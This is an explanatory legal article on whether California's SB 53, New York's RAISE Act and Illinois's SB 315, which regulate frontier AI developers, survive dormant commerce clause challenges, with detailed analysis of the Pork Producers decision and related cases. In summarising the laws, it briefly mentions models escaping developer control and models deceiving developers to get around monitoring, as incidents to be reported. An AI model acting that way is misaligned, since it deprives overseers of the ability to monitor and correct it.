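# Constitutional limits on state regulation of frontier AI development

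## State frontier AI laws and the constitutional rules invoked against them

Frontier AI models are the general-purpose systems that companies train with the most computing power, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on how the biggest developers of these models manage the risk of a catastrophe, but Congress has not. In June 2026, an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), described federal legislation as stalled. In early December, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) still treated a national standard as a possible result of the midterm elections.

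For now, three states regulate an industry that sells its products in all fifty. The Trump administration and some of the industry's investors object. They argue, in part, that the Constitution bars a state from burdening interstate commerce in this way, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. The administration has also threatened to withhold federal money from states that keep such laws. The strength of the constitutional argument depends a good deal on what the laws make companies do and where the companies do it.

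### What the three laws require

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts to propose an alternative. SB 53 grew out of their report, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

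New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in 2025 and then replaced nearly all of it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

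The acts share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, and often use the same sentences. New York's legislators kept California's line about wildfire forecasting in their findings. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also centre on published safety frameworks, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank.

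The three enacted laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three define a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Neither threshold depends on where the company trained the model or how much of the revenue came from the state's residents.

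All three legislatures are concerned with "catastrophic risk." This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people anywhere, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

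Most of the acts' requirements apply to large developers. Each must write and publish a safety framework (the acts call it a "frontier AI framework") covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company would consider a model dangerous, the mitigations it would then apply, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its own models inside the company. Model weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model responds, so anyone who steals them has the model. The company must review the framework every year, publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, and comply with the framework.

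When any frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. They must also send the state nonpublic summaries of any assessment of the risk from internal use, by default every three months.

Large and smaller frontier developers must both report "critical safety incidents". Some of these involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, if the episode shows materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no one is harmed. This could happen inside a laboratory, with a model that no customer has used. California allows 15 days for a report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which can start once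 the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

Only Illinois requires an independent audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside firm each year to check its compliance with the framework and transparency duties. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required similar annual audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the enacted version has no audit requirement.

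Unlike California, New York and Illinois have a registration requirement. New York's codified text, the State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires a large developer to have an up-to-date disclosure statement on file before it builds, releases or runs a frontier model "in whole or in part" in the state. The statement names the company's owners and contacts, and the company pays a share of the cost of running the registration scheme. New York opened its registration portal in November 2026, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register by January 1, 2027. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

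The table compares the acts, and its last column shows whether each duty governs what a company does (how it trains, secures and uses its models) or what it discloses.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | What the duty governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | – |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | – |
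| Revenue threshold for "large" developers | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same | – |
| Safety framework (large developers) | Write, publish and comply | Same, with topics described "in detail" | Same, from 2028 | Both: publishing is disclosure; complying reaches training and internal use |
| Report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disclosure to the public |
| Internal-use risk assessments (large developers) | Summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | Summaries to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Summaries to the Emergency Management Agency | Disclosure to the state, about internal use |
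| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | Disclosure to the authorities, sometimes about internal events |
| Independent audit (large developers) | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | Both: outside inspection of internal practice, then a published report |
| Registration (large developers) | None | Before developing, deploying or operating a model in the state; renewed every two years | Same; renewed yearly | Disclosure, as a condition of activity in the state |
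| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes | Conduct towards employees |
| Maximum civil penalty (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; $1,000 a day for not registering | Same as New York | – |
| Clause tying the act to the state | None | Covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | In the registration section only | – |

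From 2027, Illinois requires a large developer to summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, but the state does not require a framework until 2028. This mismatch probably matters little in practice, because California uses the same thresholds and has required a framework since January 2026.

New York's act also exempts accredited colleges and universities "in New York state" when they do academic research on AI, as well as Empire AI, a research consortium set up under state law. Universities elsewhere get no such exemption, which bears on whether the act favours local interests.

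### Conduct and disclosure

None of the acts prohibits training or releasing models deemed too dangerous, and none sets a minimum level of safety. This restraint has won some support from people who are usually wary of regulation. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

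These laws require more than disclosure. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" its framework, and each state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. The state therefore enforces commitments that the developer chose itself. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to certain safeguards on unreleased weights stored in a Texas data centre. If the developer drops those safeguards, SB 53 on its face lets California's attorney general sue over conduct in Texas involving a product that nobody in California could yet buy.

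The internal-use summaries are harder to classify. They are disclosures, and the company could file them without changing how it uses its models, but they describe activity that may never reach the state's market. The report that accompanies a new release is easier to classify because it concerns a product offered to customers, though California's text does not require that any of those customers live in California. New York's legislature addressed this by limiting the whole act to models with some presence in the state, but "in whole or in part" is a loose limit for software that anyone can reach over the internet.

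### The federal order and the constitutional rules

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It directs the Justice Department to form a task force to sue over state AI laws, the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones, and federal agencies to look for grants, including broadband money, that they could deny to the states concerned. As Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an executive order can only announce policy and instruct federal officials, so it cannot itself preempt (displace) state law.

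The order's complaint that state laws "sometimes impermissibly regulate beyond State borders" echoes an earlier argument. According to Bullock, who works at the legal research group LawAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made that argument in September 2025, and its targets included New York's RAISE Act. Bullock thinks the argument is unlikely to succeed in court. Assessing it requires four pieces of constitutional law.

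Article I of the Constitution authorises Congress to regulate commerce "among the several States". The Supreme Court reads this commerce power broadly. In Wickard v. Filburn (1942), it let Congress limit how much wheat a farmer grew largely for use on his own farm, because such wheat, added up across many farms, affected the national market. On that reading, Congress could almost certainly regulate how companies train AI models for sale across the country. It could also preempt the state laws, since the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. California's SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

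Congress needs a grant of power in the Constitution for each thing it does, while a state has a general authority, called the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of its people. Building codes, vaccination requirements and frontier AI laws all rest on this power. In SB 53, the California Legislature cites hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as reasons to act. Few people dispute that preventing such things is a proper aim for a state, but a law with a proper aim can still conflict with another part of the Constitution. Critics of these laws usually invoke the dormant commerce clause.

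The dormant commerce clause is a limit on state laws that courts have inferred from the Constitution's commerce clause, which gives a power to Congress but does not address what states may do when Congress has not used it. Courts inferred the limit largely to prevent the kind of trade war that states waged against one another before 1787. Because it rests on inference, some judges, including Justice Clarence Thomas, have argued that it has no basis in the text. Congress can also lift the limit by authorising state laws that courts would otherwise strike down.

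Courts have used three tests to decide whether a state law crosses the limit. The most settled is discrimination, which here means favouring in-state economic interests over out-of-state competitors through a law's text, purpose or effect. Courts nearly always strike down a discriminatory law, unless the state can show that it had no other way to serve a legitimate local purpose. Bullock gives the example of a state that imposes burdensome rules on out-of-state AI developers but exempts its own. None of the three acts treats companies differently based on where they are located, although New York's exemption for its own universities deserves a closer look.

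Extraterritoriality is the objection that a state law controls conduct or transactions outside the state. The Court has used it against laws that tied a product's price in one state to its price in another, so that a seller had to consider one state's law before changing its price in the other. Critics can raise the same objection to the duty to comply with a safety framework and to the reports on internal use, because a company may do all of its training and internal testing in another state.

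Under the Pike balancing test, from Pike v. Bruce Church (1970), a state law that treats local and outside businesses alike fails only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". For the AI laws, the burden is mostly the cost of compliance, including satisfying several states at once. Levi and colleagues already describe an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. But the three acts overlap so heavily that one framework could probably satisfy all of them, and their claimed benefit is preventing mass casualties.

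It is uncertain how much force the last two tests retain after National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), hereafter Pork Producers, which upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs. Bullock takes the decision to mean that state laws generally survive unless they purposefully discriminate against outsiders. He adds that those who argue against the AI laws often ignore the decision or rely on its dissents.

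The remaining piece is the spending power. Article I lets Congress tax and spend for the general welfare, and Congress may attach conditions to the money it gives states. Congress may not order a state legislature to pass or repeal a law, but it may, within limits, offer states money to do so. In South Dakota v. Dole (1987), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold a small share of highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. A state can refuse the money and keep its law, unless the sum is so large that the state has no real choice.

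The spending power belongs to Congress, so a federal department can place only those conditions on a grant that a statute permits. When the White House threatens California's grants without an act of Congress supporting the threat, the department that runs each grant has to find authority for the condition in the statute that created the program.

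## What the Supreme Court decided in the pork case

In November 2018, about 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 12, a ballot measure on the treatment of farm animals. It bans the sale in California of whole pork meat from breeding pigs kept in spaces where they could not lie down, stand up, stretch out their limbs or turn around, and from those pigs' immediate offspring. It also sets a minimum floor area for each pig. Because the ban is on sales, it applies equally to pork from pigs raised in California and in Iowa.

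Two trade groups, the National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation, sued soon afterwards. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4 in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), and the justices wrote five separate opinions. Bullock complains that critics of the state AI laws rely on the dissents, so it is important to know which statements had majority support.

California imports almost all the pork it consumes, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh put its share of the national consumer market at 13%. Most of the cost of compliance would therefore fall, at least initially, on farms and processors in other states. The producers estimated that Proposition 12 would raise production costs by 9.2% at the farm, or more than $13 a pig. They said farmers would have to spend between $290 million and $348 million to rebuild pig housing and make up for lost productivity. Processors,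 which cut up each pig and send the parts to different buyers around the country, would also have to invest in keeping the pork they could sell in California separate from the rest. But the producers acknowledged that 28% of the industry had already moved to some form of group housing for pregnant pigs, in response to customers and to other states' laws.

No court tested these figures. The trial judge dismissed the case in 2020 for failing to state a valid legal claim. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the dismissal in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2021). In deciding whether to dismiss a case on this ground, a court assumes the plaintiff's plausible factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law.

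At the Supreme Court, the federal government argued for the producers, and 26 states led by Indiana filed a brief on the same side. Illinois led the states supporting California's defense of Proposition 12, and New York joined them. California, Illinois and New York are the three states that now have frontier AI laws.

The producers conceded that Proposition 12 places the same burdens on pig farmers in California as on those elsewhere. They said that the rule against protectionist state laws, which is the core of the dormant commerce clause, was "not in issue here". They therefore had to rely on extraterritoriality and Pike balancing.

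### The proposed rule against effects in other states

The producers asked for what they called an "almost per se" rule against extraterritorial state laws. Under it, courts would strike down nearly every state law that had the practical effect of controlling commerce outside the state, whether or not the state meant to favour its own businesses. The producers drew the rule from three older cases about price controls on milk, liquor and beer.

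All nine justices rejected a per se rule against laws with extraterritorial effects. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for a majority of five, read the price-control cases as examples of states deliberately taking away outsiders' competitive advantages. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the other four, agreed that precedent did not support such a rule.

Gorsuch also thought the rule would invalidate far too many state laws. Some people and companies move to escape a state's income tax, and manufacturers consider environmental laws when choosing where to build. Libel law, securities rules and charity registration also affect what people do in other states. He wrote that many state laws, "maybe most", control behaviour elsewhere in this practical sense, and that a rule against them would invite endless litigation and inconsistent results.

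The Supreme Court left some territorial limits in place. For example, Gorsuch wrote that a state cannot exempt a neighbouring state's residents from that neighbour's tax on securities. A state also may not prosecute another state's citizen for something done elsewhere if that person neither intended nor caused harm in the prosecuting state. He based such limits on the Constitution's structure, clauses such as the Due Process Clause, and the rule against discrimination.

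In a footnote, Gorsuch distinguished Edgar v. MITE Corp. (1982), which concerned an Illinois law on corporate takeovers. A plurality of the justices (the largest group behind a result when no majority agrees on the reasons) had refused to enforce that law under the dormant commerce clause. Gorsuch explained that the law directly regulated transactions that took place wholly outside Illinois, among people with no connection to the state. The pork producers could not make that claim about Proposition 12, because they acknowledged that it covers only pork that companies choose to sell in California. The frontier AI laws are harder to classify, since some of their duties do not depend on a sale.

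### The Pike claim

The Court was much more divided over Pike balancing. The plaintiff must show that the state law substantially burdens interstate commerce before a court does any weighing.

Five justices agreed that the test is mainly for detecting protectionism that a law's wording conceals. In Pike, Arizona had ordered that cantaloupes grown in the state also be packed there. In practice, the order kept packing business in Arizona that companies could have done more cheaply elsewhere. The Court has also protected trucks, trains and other means of transport from some state rules, but, as Gorsuch wrote, "Pigs are not trucks or trains." He acknowledged that the Court had left the "courtroom door open" to challenges against laws that burden commerce without discriminating, but he found the producers' claim "well outside Pike's heartland".

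The five justices did not agree on why the claim failed. Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett, thought that no court could weigh the law's costs against its benefits, because the costs were economic and fell on some businesses, while the benefits were largely moral, with some possible gains for consumers' health. He borrowed Justice Antonin Scalia's comparison of such a task to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. The producers had admitted that a state may ban goods it considers immoral, such as those made with child labour, wherever they come from. Gorsuch added that if a single national rule was so important, the producers could ask Congress for one, as they had already done several times without success.

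Gorsuch gave a different reason in another part of his opinion, which Thomas and Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan joined. These four thought the producers had not plausibly alleged a substantial burden. They relied on Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland (1978), which concerned a Maryland law barring oil producers from running petrol stations. Maryland had no oil producers, so the law fell entirely on out-of-state companies. The Court upheld it anyway because other out-of-state companies would probably take over the business. On this view, the dormant commerce clause protects the interstate market but not any company's preferred way of operating in it.

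The four justices saw the same pattern in the pork industry. A producer could give all its pigs more room, keep its California supply separate, or stop selling in California. If some producers left, others would probably replace them, and several smaller out-of-state farms had filed a brief welcoming the opportunity. Companies could also pass some of the cost on to Californians, and the four did not consider it a constitutional harm that the people who had voted for the law would pay higher prices.

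### Why Barrett's vote decided the claim

Barrett agreed that courts could not weigh Proposition 12's costs against its benefits, but she disagreed with the four justices who saw no substantial burden. She wrote that the producers had plausibly alleged costs that were "pervasive, burdensome" and would fall mostly outside California. If courts could have compared the costs and benefits, she would have let the claim proceed.

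Sotomayor and Kagan took the opposite position on both points. Sotomayor wrote separately that courts can generally weigh unlike costs and benefits, and do so in other areas of law. She rejected the claim for the "much narrower reason" that the producers had not alleged a substantial burden.

| Question | Gorsuch, Thomas | Barrett | Sotomayor, Kagan | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
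| Does the dormant commerce clause contain an "almost per se" rule against out-of-state effects? | No | No | No | No | 9–0 against |
| Can courts weigh this law's burdens against its benefits? | No | No | Yes | Yes | 6–3 yes |
| Did the producers plausibly allege a substantial burden? | No | Yes | No | Yes | 5–4 yes |
| Should the Pike claim go forward? | No | No | No | Yes | 5–4 no |

The producers had a majority on each of the two questions their Pike claim depended on, but they still lost. A justice had to answer yes to both questions to vote for them, and only Roberts and the three who joined him did. Legal theorists call this kind of result a doctrinal paradox. California needed all five of its votes, so the outcome would also have changed if Sotomayor or Kagan had taken a different view of the burden. Barrett's vote stands out because she was the only one of the five who accepted that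 the burden was substantial, so only her view of balancing kept her from voting to let the claim go ahead.

Barrett wrote that in most cases the Pike test reflects common sense, because a burden that falls heavily and inexplicably on outsiders may be a sign of discrimination. In this case, she objected to weighing a moral judgment by California's voters against "dollars and cents". It is unclear how she would treat a law with more measurable benefits, such as fewer deaths or less property damage.

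### The opinions of Roberts and Kavanaugh

Roberts's dissent, which Justices Samuel Alito, Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, would have sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit rather than striking down Proposition 12. The Ninth Circuit would then have decided whether the alleged burden could plausibly be "clearly excessive" compared with the benefits.

Roberts's main criticism was that the Ninth Circuit had treated every harm the producers described as a compliance cost. He compared the case with Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines (1959), in which Illinois had required trucks to use a particular kind of mudguard. Each set cost $30 or more. Drivers from states with a different standard might also have needed two to four hours of labour to change them at the border, and the work could be dangerous. The Court had considered all of these harms together. Roberts thought the pork producers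 had likewise described harm to the national market as well as their own compliance costs. They alleged that pork supply chains were so interconnected that even farmers who did not want to sell in California would have to follow its rules. They also predicted more disease among pigs and the loss of established farming practices.

Roberts also answered the objection about weighing unlike things. Courts have weighed clean streets against freedom of speech, and a person's privacy against society's interest in using surgery to search for evidence. He saw no way for judges to avoid such comparisons entirely.

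Gorsuch replied that this approach would let one unhappy producer and one sympathetic judge overturn a state's ban on horsemeat or fireworks. He also thought it would punish large states for their size, since their rules nearly always influence companies elsewhere. Only Thomas and Barrett joined this part of his opinion. Roberts responded that he was concerned with laws that force compliance on producers who do not want to sell in the regulating state, not with ordinary cross-border effects. Even then, a court could strike down such a law only if its burden clearly exceeded its benefits.

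On this point the justices disagreed about a factual prediction as much as about the law. The four who found no substantial burden noted that several large processors had begun to change their operations, or had said they would. That suggests compliance was feasible, but it doesn't show that a farmer who sold only in other states could keep using the old methods, which was Roberts's concern. A trial might have settled that question, and Roberts's case for letting the claim proceed seems strongest here.

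Kavanaugh also wrote alone, in a sharper tone. He thought it practically impossible for the industry to separate pigs by destination, and too costly for many producers to give up 13% of the market. He argued that California was in effect regulating pig farming across the country, and that other states could copy the method. He imagined states banning fruit picked by immigrants without legal status, goods made by workers earning less than $20 an hour, or goods from companies that do or do not pay for their employees' abortions.

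He then listed three other parts of the Constitution that might limit laws like Proposition 12, without saying that a challenge under any of them would succeed:

- **The Import-Export Clause** bars states from taxing imports and exports without Congress's consent. Since 1869 the Court has applied it only to foreign trade, but Scalia and Thomas have questioned that limit.
- **The Privileges and Immunities Clause** entitles citizens of each state to the privileges of citizens in the others. Kavanaugh thought that one state's effort to regulate production in another could raise questions under it.
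- **The Full Faith and Credit Clause** requires each state to respect the public acts of the others. According to the producers, Ohio law expressly allowed the housing methods that California's law condemned.

Pork producers soon used the arguments on this list to challenge a similar Massachusetts law, and lost. In *Triumph Foods, LLC v. Campbell*, Judge Gelpí (2025) wrote for the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts. The court rejected the Privileges and Immunities claim because the clause does not protect corporations, an obstacle that any incorporated AI developer would also face. It also rejected the claims under the other two clauses, according to Justia's *Agriculture Law Opinion Summaries*. Kavanaugh's suggestions have so far done little to help pork producers, though the ruling does not bind courts in other regions.

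### What binds a lower court

Lower courts must follow the parts of Gorsuch's opinion that five justices joined. They cannot strike down a state law merely because it has large practical effects elsewhere. They must also treat discrimination as the centre of the dormant commerce clause, and use "extreme caution" before blocking a state law that Congress has left alone.

Pike balancing also survives. Only three justices thought that courts could not weigh a law like Proposition 12, and a lower court may not discard a Supreme Court precedent because three justices doubt it. Kavanaugh described the six justices who would keep balancing as the majority on that question. Gorsuch objected that four of the six were dissenters, who do not speak for the Court.

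It is less clear whether the finding that the producers had alleged no substantial burden binds lower courts. Under Marks v. United States (1977), when no single explanation has five votes, lower courts follow the narrowest ground offered by the justices who supported the result. Kavanaugh assumed that the narrowest ground was the four-justice opinion based on Exxon. Sotomayor's description of her own reason as "much narrower" somewhat supports that reading.

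The Ninth Circuit took a different view in *Iowa Pork Producers Association v. Bonta* (2024), another challenge to Proposition 12. The judges looked for an explanation that was a "logical subset" of the other and found none. Believing that courts are unable to balance doesn't require believing that the burden is small, or vice versa, and Barrett held only the first belief. The judges concluded that only the "specific result" of *Pork Producers* bound them on the *Pike* claim. This seems the better reading, because California could not have won without Barrett's vote, and she expressly rejected the *Exxon* reasoning. Gorsuch wrote that the judgment depended equally on both explanations.

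Because the Supreme Court had given no controlling explanation, the Ninth Circuit applied its own 2021 decision when it ruled in 2024. The 2021 decision holds that a law that raises compliance costs, "without more", does not significantly burden interstate commerce, so the Iowa producers lost too. Judge Consuelo Callahan agreed with the result but wrote separately to count the votes of all nine justices. By her count, six accepted balancing and five saw a substantial burden, and she would have sent the case back to the trial court if the 2021 decision had not prevented it. Her colleagues answered that their circuit does not count dissents when it decides what a divided Supreme Court has held. The 2021 decision is precedent, but the 2024 ruling is not because it is unpublished.

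The disagreement over Marks matters to a plaintiff mainly in close cases. A complaint that closely resembles the pork producers' will fail on either reading, but one with stronger evidence of harm to the interstate market might not. Kavanaugh thought a better-pleaded challenge could succeed even against Proposition 12.

The Supreme Court could have clarified the point in the Iowa producers' appeal, but it declined to hear the case on June 30, 2025, as Koons (2025) reported. A year later it also declined to hear the Massachusetts case, although that petition asked the justices to find that federal law displaced the state's rules, according to The New Lede's *Supreme Court denies pork industry appeal of animal welfare law* (2026). A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so the 2021 decision still binds federal trial courts in California, where a company would probably challenge SB 53. New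 York and Illinois are in other circuits, whose judges can decide for themselves how heavy a burden has to be.

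## Discrimination against out-of-state companies

The pork producers had conceded that Proposition 12 treated Californian and outside farmers alike, so they never claimed discrimination, the argument with the widest support among judges. Companies that challenge the AI laws could make that claim. In *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a panel discussion published by Andreessen Horowitz, the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina says that basically all the justices accept the rule against discrimination. His examples of discriminatory laws are New Jersey's ban on other states' garbage in its landfills and a Hawaiian tax break for liquor made from Hawaiian crops.

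A law can discriminate in its text, as New Jersey's did, by naming outsiders and treating them worse. It can also have neutral wording but a protectionist purpose, which judges look for in the statute as a whole, its history, and how closely its terms fit the state's claimed aim. Finally, a law can discriminate in its effects, which is harder to identify. Judge Gelpí, writing for the First Circuit in the Massachusetts pork case, asked whether a law in practice disproportionately burdens out-of-state interests and gives in-state ones an advantage, among "similarly situated entities in a market". A challenger therefore has to show that the law benefits in-state interests as well as burdening outsiders.

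If the challenger shows that the law discriminates, the state must show that no nondiscriminatory rule could have served its purpose. States nearly always fail, because local businesses usually pose the same danger, and the state could have regulated them too. A rare exception was Maine v. Taylor (1986), in which the Supreme Court upheld Maine's ban on imported live baitfish because nobody had a reliable way to inspect them for parasites.

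### When a burden on outsiders counts

The thresholds in the three AI laws depend on computing power and revenue. Bullock notes that even people who think such laws violate the commerce clause typically accept that the laws don't discriminate. A challenger would probably have to rely on the laws' effects. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, so SB 53 mostly regulates California's own industry. In New York and Illinois, nearly all the cost may fall on companies based elsewhere.

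In *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an uneven burden on out-of-state companies does not by itself establish discrimination. Maryland had barred oil refiners from running petrol stations, and the ban affected only interstate companies. It covered about 5% of the state's 3,800 stations, including 36 run by Exxon. The oil companies argued that Maryland had created "a protected enclave" for its independent dealers.

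Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for seven justices, noted that out-of-state retailers that sold petrol but did not refine it, such as Sears and Pantry Pride, could still compete with Maryland's dealers on equal terms. The law had moved business from one kind of company to another without giving local dealers an advantage over out-of-state dealers. Stevens added in a footnote that a law may be discriminatory if it raises the market share of local goods and lowers that of outside goods. Maryland's law could not have had that effect, because all of the state's petrol came from outside.

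Justice Harry Blackmun dissented from this part of the decision. Of the companies the law shut out of retailing, 95% were from other states, and local businesses ran more than 99% of the stations it protected. He thought a state could now ban its strongest outside competitors and defend the ban by pointing to the weaker ones it had allowed to stay. He also noted that the legislature had exempted petrol wholesalers, many of them local, after they asked it to.

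Blackmun's warning has some force for petrol, since Maryland had thousands of local dealers who stood to gain. It is weaker for AI because New York and Illinois have no comparable group of local frontier developers that could take customers from OpenAI or Google. If compliance costs drove one Californian company out of Illinois, its customers would probably move to another Californian company.

A year before Exxon, the Court struck down a neutrally worded law because of its effects. The North Carolina law in Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission (1977) required closed containers of apples to carry either the federal grade or no grade. Washington State had its own grading system, which buyers around the country trusted and whose standards equaled or exceeded the federal ones.

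The Court found that the law hurt Washington's growers in several ways. Some had to cover up the grades already printed on their cartons, at a cost of 5 to 15 cents each, while North Carolina's growers had nothing to change. Washington's growers also lost the benefit of a reputation they had paid to build. They had to sell superior apples under the ordinary federal label, which made local apples look better by comparison.

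The law also showed signs of a protectionist purpose. North Carolina's agriculture commissioner wrote that the state's own producers were "mainly responsible for this legislation being passed". The Court didn't need to rely on this, because the state could not justify the law's effects. North Carolina said it was protecting consumers from confusing labels, but it allowed apples with no grade, and shoppers seldom saw the closed containers. It could have let growers print a state grade beside the federal one.

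The frontier AI laws have little in common with North Carolina's. They don't stop a developer from advertising a safety record or a certificate from another state, and Illinois expressly encourages disclosures that go beyond industry practice. New York's legislature found that the major developers already had their own safety frameworks. This suggests that the laws add only modest costs for them, though the duty to comply with a framework and the Illinois audit are new.

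The evidence of purpose also differs. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that Illinois lawmakers, urged by industry lobbyists, were seeking a "de facto" national standard. Trying to set national policy may raise other constitutional objections, but it isn't a plan to help Illinois companies at the expense of Californian ones.

The First Circuit applied Exxon and Hunt to a Massachusetts pork law in 2025. The plaintiffs in Triumph Foods v. Campbell argued that the law was discriminatory because no farmer in the state was using the banned pens when voters approved it, so only out-of-state farmers had to change. Relying on Exxon, the court held that a rule that applies to everyone does not discriminate merely because more of the businesses it affects are in other states. It distinguished Hunt because the pork producers had no reputation like that of Washington's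 apples for the law to take away.

Gelpí also noted that pork production in Massachusetts fell between 2021 and 2022. That is weak evidence about the law's effect, because the law became enforceable only in August 2023. But the plaintiffs had the burden of proof and offered no good evidence that local farmers had gained.

### Thresholds that spare smaller firms

Family Winemakers of California v. Jenkins (2010), which Gelpí discussed at length, is a more promising precedent for a challenger. Massachusetts had let wineries producing up to 30,000 gallons of grape wine a year sell through wholesalers, through shops and directly to consumers at the same time. Larger wineries had to choose between wholesalers and direct sales. The law did not mention location, but every winery above the limit was in another state.

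The First Circuit struck the law down. Most Massachusetts wineries had taken the small-winery licence, and they sold 71% of their production through retail outlets. They could also combine sales methods, using the cheapest one for each wine, while their larger competitors lost sales. The judges concluded that Massachusetts had designed the limit to give its wineries this advantage.

A company might say that the $500 million revenue threshold does the same for AI developers in New York. If every large developer is from out of state and every local one is small, the number could serve as a substitute for location. But the comparison breaks down in several places:

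- New York and Illinois use the same figure as California, where it catches the state's own largest companies. It would be an odd choice for legislators who wanted to protect businesses in Albany or Chicago.
- A local company gets no permanent protection. IBM, based in New York, has revenue far above $500 million, and it would be a large developer as soon as it began training a model above the computing threshold.
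- Many of the smaller AI companies in New York build products on top of models from OpenAI or Anthropic. They are those companies' customers more than their competitors, so a cost imposed on large developers may even be passed on to them.
- Small frontier developers still have to publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.

The computing threshold is easier to defend than the revenue threshold. A model trained with less computing power will often be less capable, so the computing threshold bears some relation to danger. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a company with $400 million in sales could train a model as capable as one from a company with $4 billion. Revenue does indicate which companies can afford the paperwork, which is a legitimate reason to exempt small firms. The exemption would become suspect if evidence showed that the exempt firms were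 mostly local and were taking business from larger out-of-state competitors because of it.

Gelpí wrote that a challenger needs "substantial" evidence of discriminatory effect when a law has neutral wording and a wholesome purpose. If Massachusetts passed its own frontier AI bill, his opinion and the wine decision would bind federal trial judges there, but they do not bind judges in New York or Illinois.

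### What an exemption can do

The pork producers who challenged Massachusetts's law won one point, which concerned an exemption. The law did not apply to sales made on the premises of a federally inspected slaughterhouse if the buyer collected the meat there. Massachusetts had three such plants, and other states had 101. Triumph Foods ran one in Missouri, but it shipped its pork to Massachusetts, so it could not use the exemption.

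In *Triumph Foods v. Campbell*, the trial judge, Young (2024), considered a hospital chain that bought pork to serve to patients. Under the law's exemption, the chain could collect cheaper, noncompliant meat from a plant in Massachusetts but could not have the same meat delivered from Missouri. Young accepted that the state might not have intended to favour its own plants, but he found the exemption discriminatory in effect. Massachusetts could not justify it, because letting noncompliant pork into the state did not serve the law's stated purpose.

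Young found an effect more readily in ruling on the exemption than Gelpí did in ruling on the rest of the law. Massachusetts had argued that its three plants could not meet a surge in demand, and Young cited no evidence that any buyer had switched. Neither side appealed this part of the decision, so the First Circuit never reviewed his reasoning. Texas A&M AgriLife's *Federal Appellate Court Upholds Massachusetts Question 3 Animal Confinement Law* reports a similar challenge to the same kind of exemption in Proposition 12.

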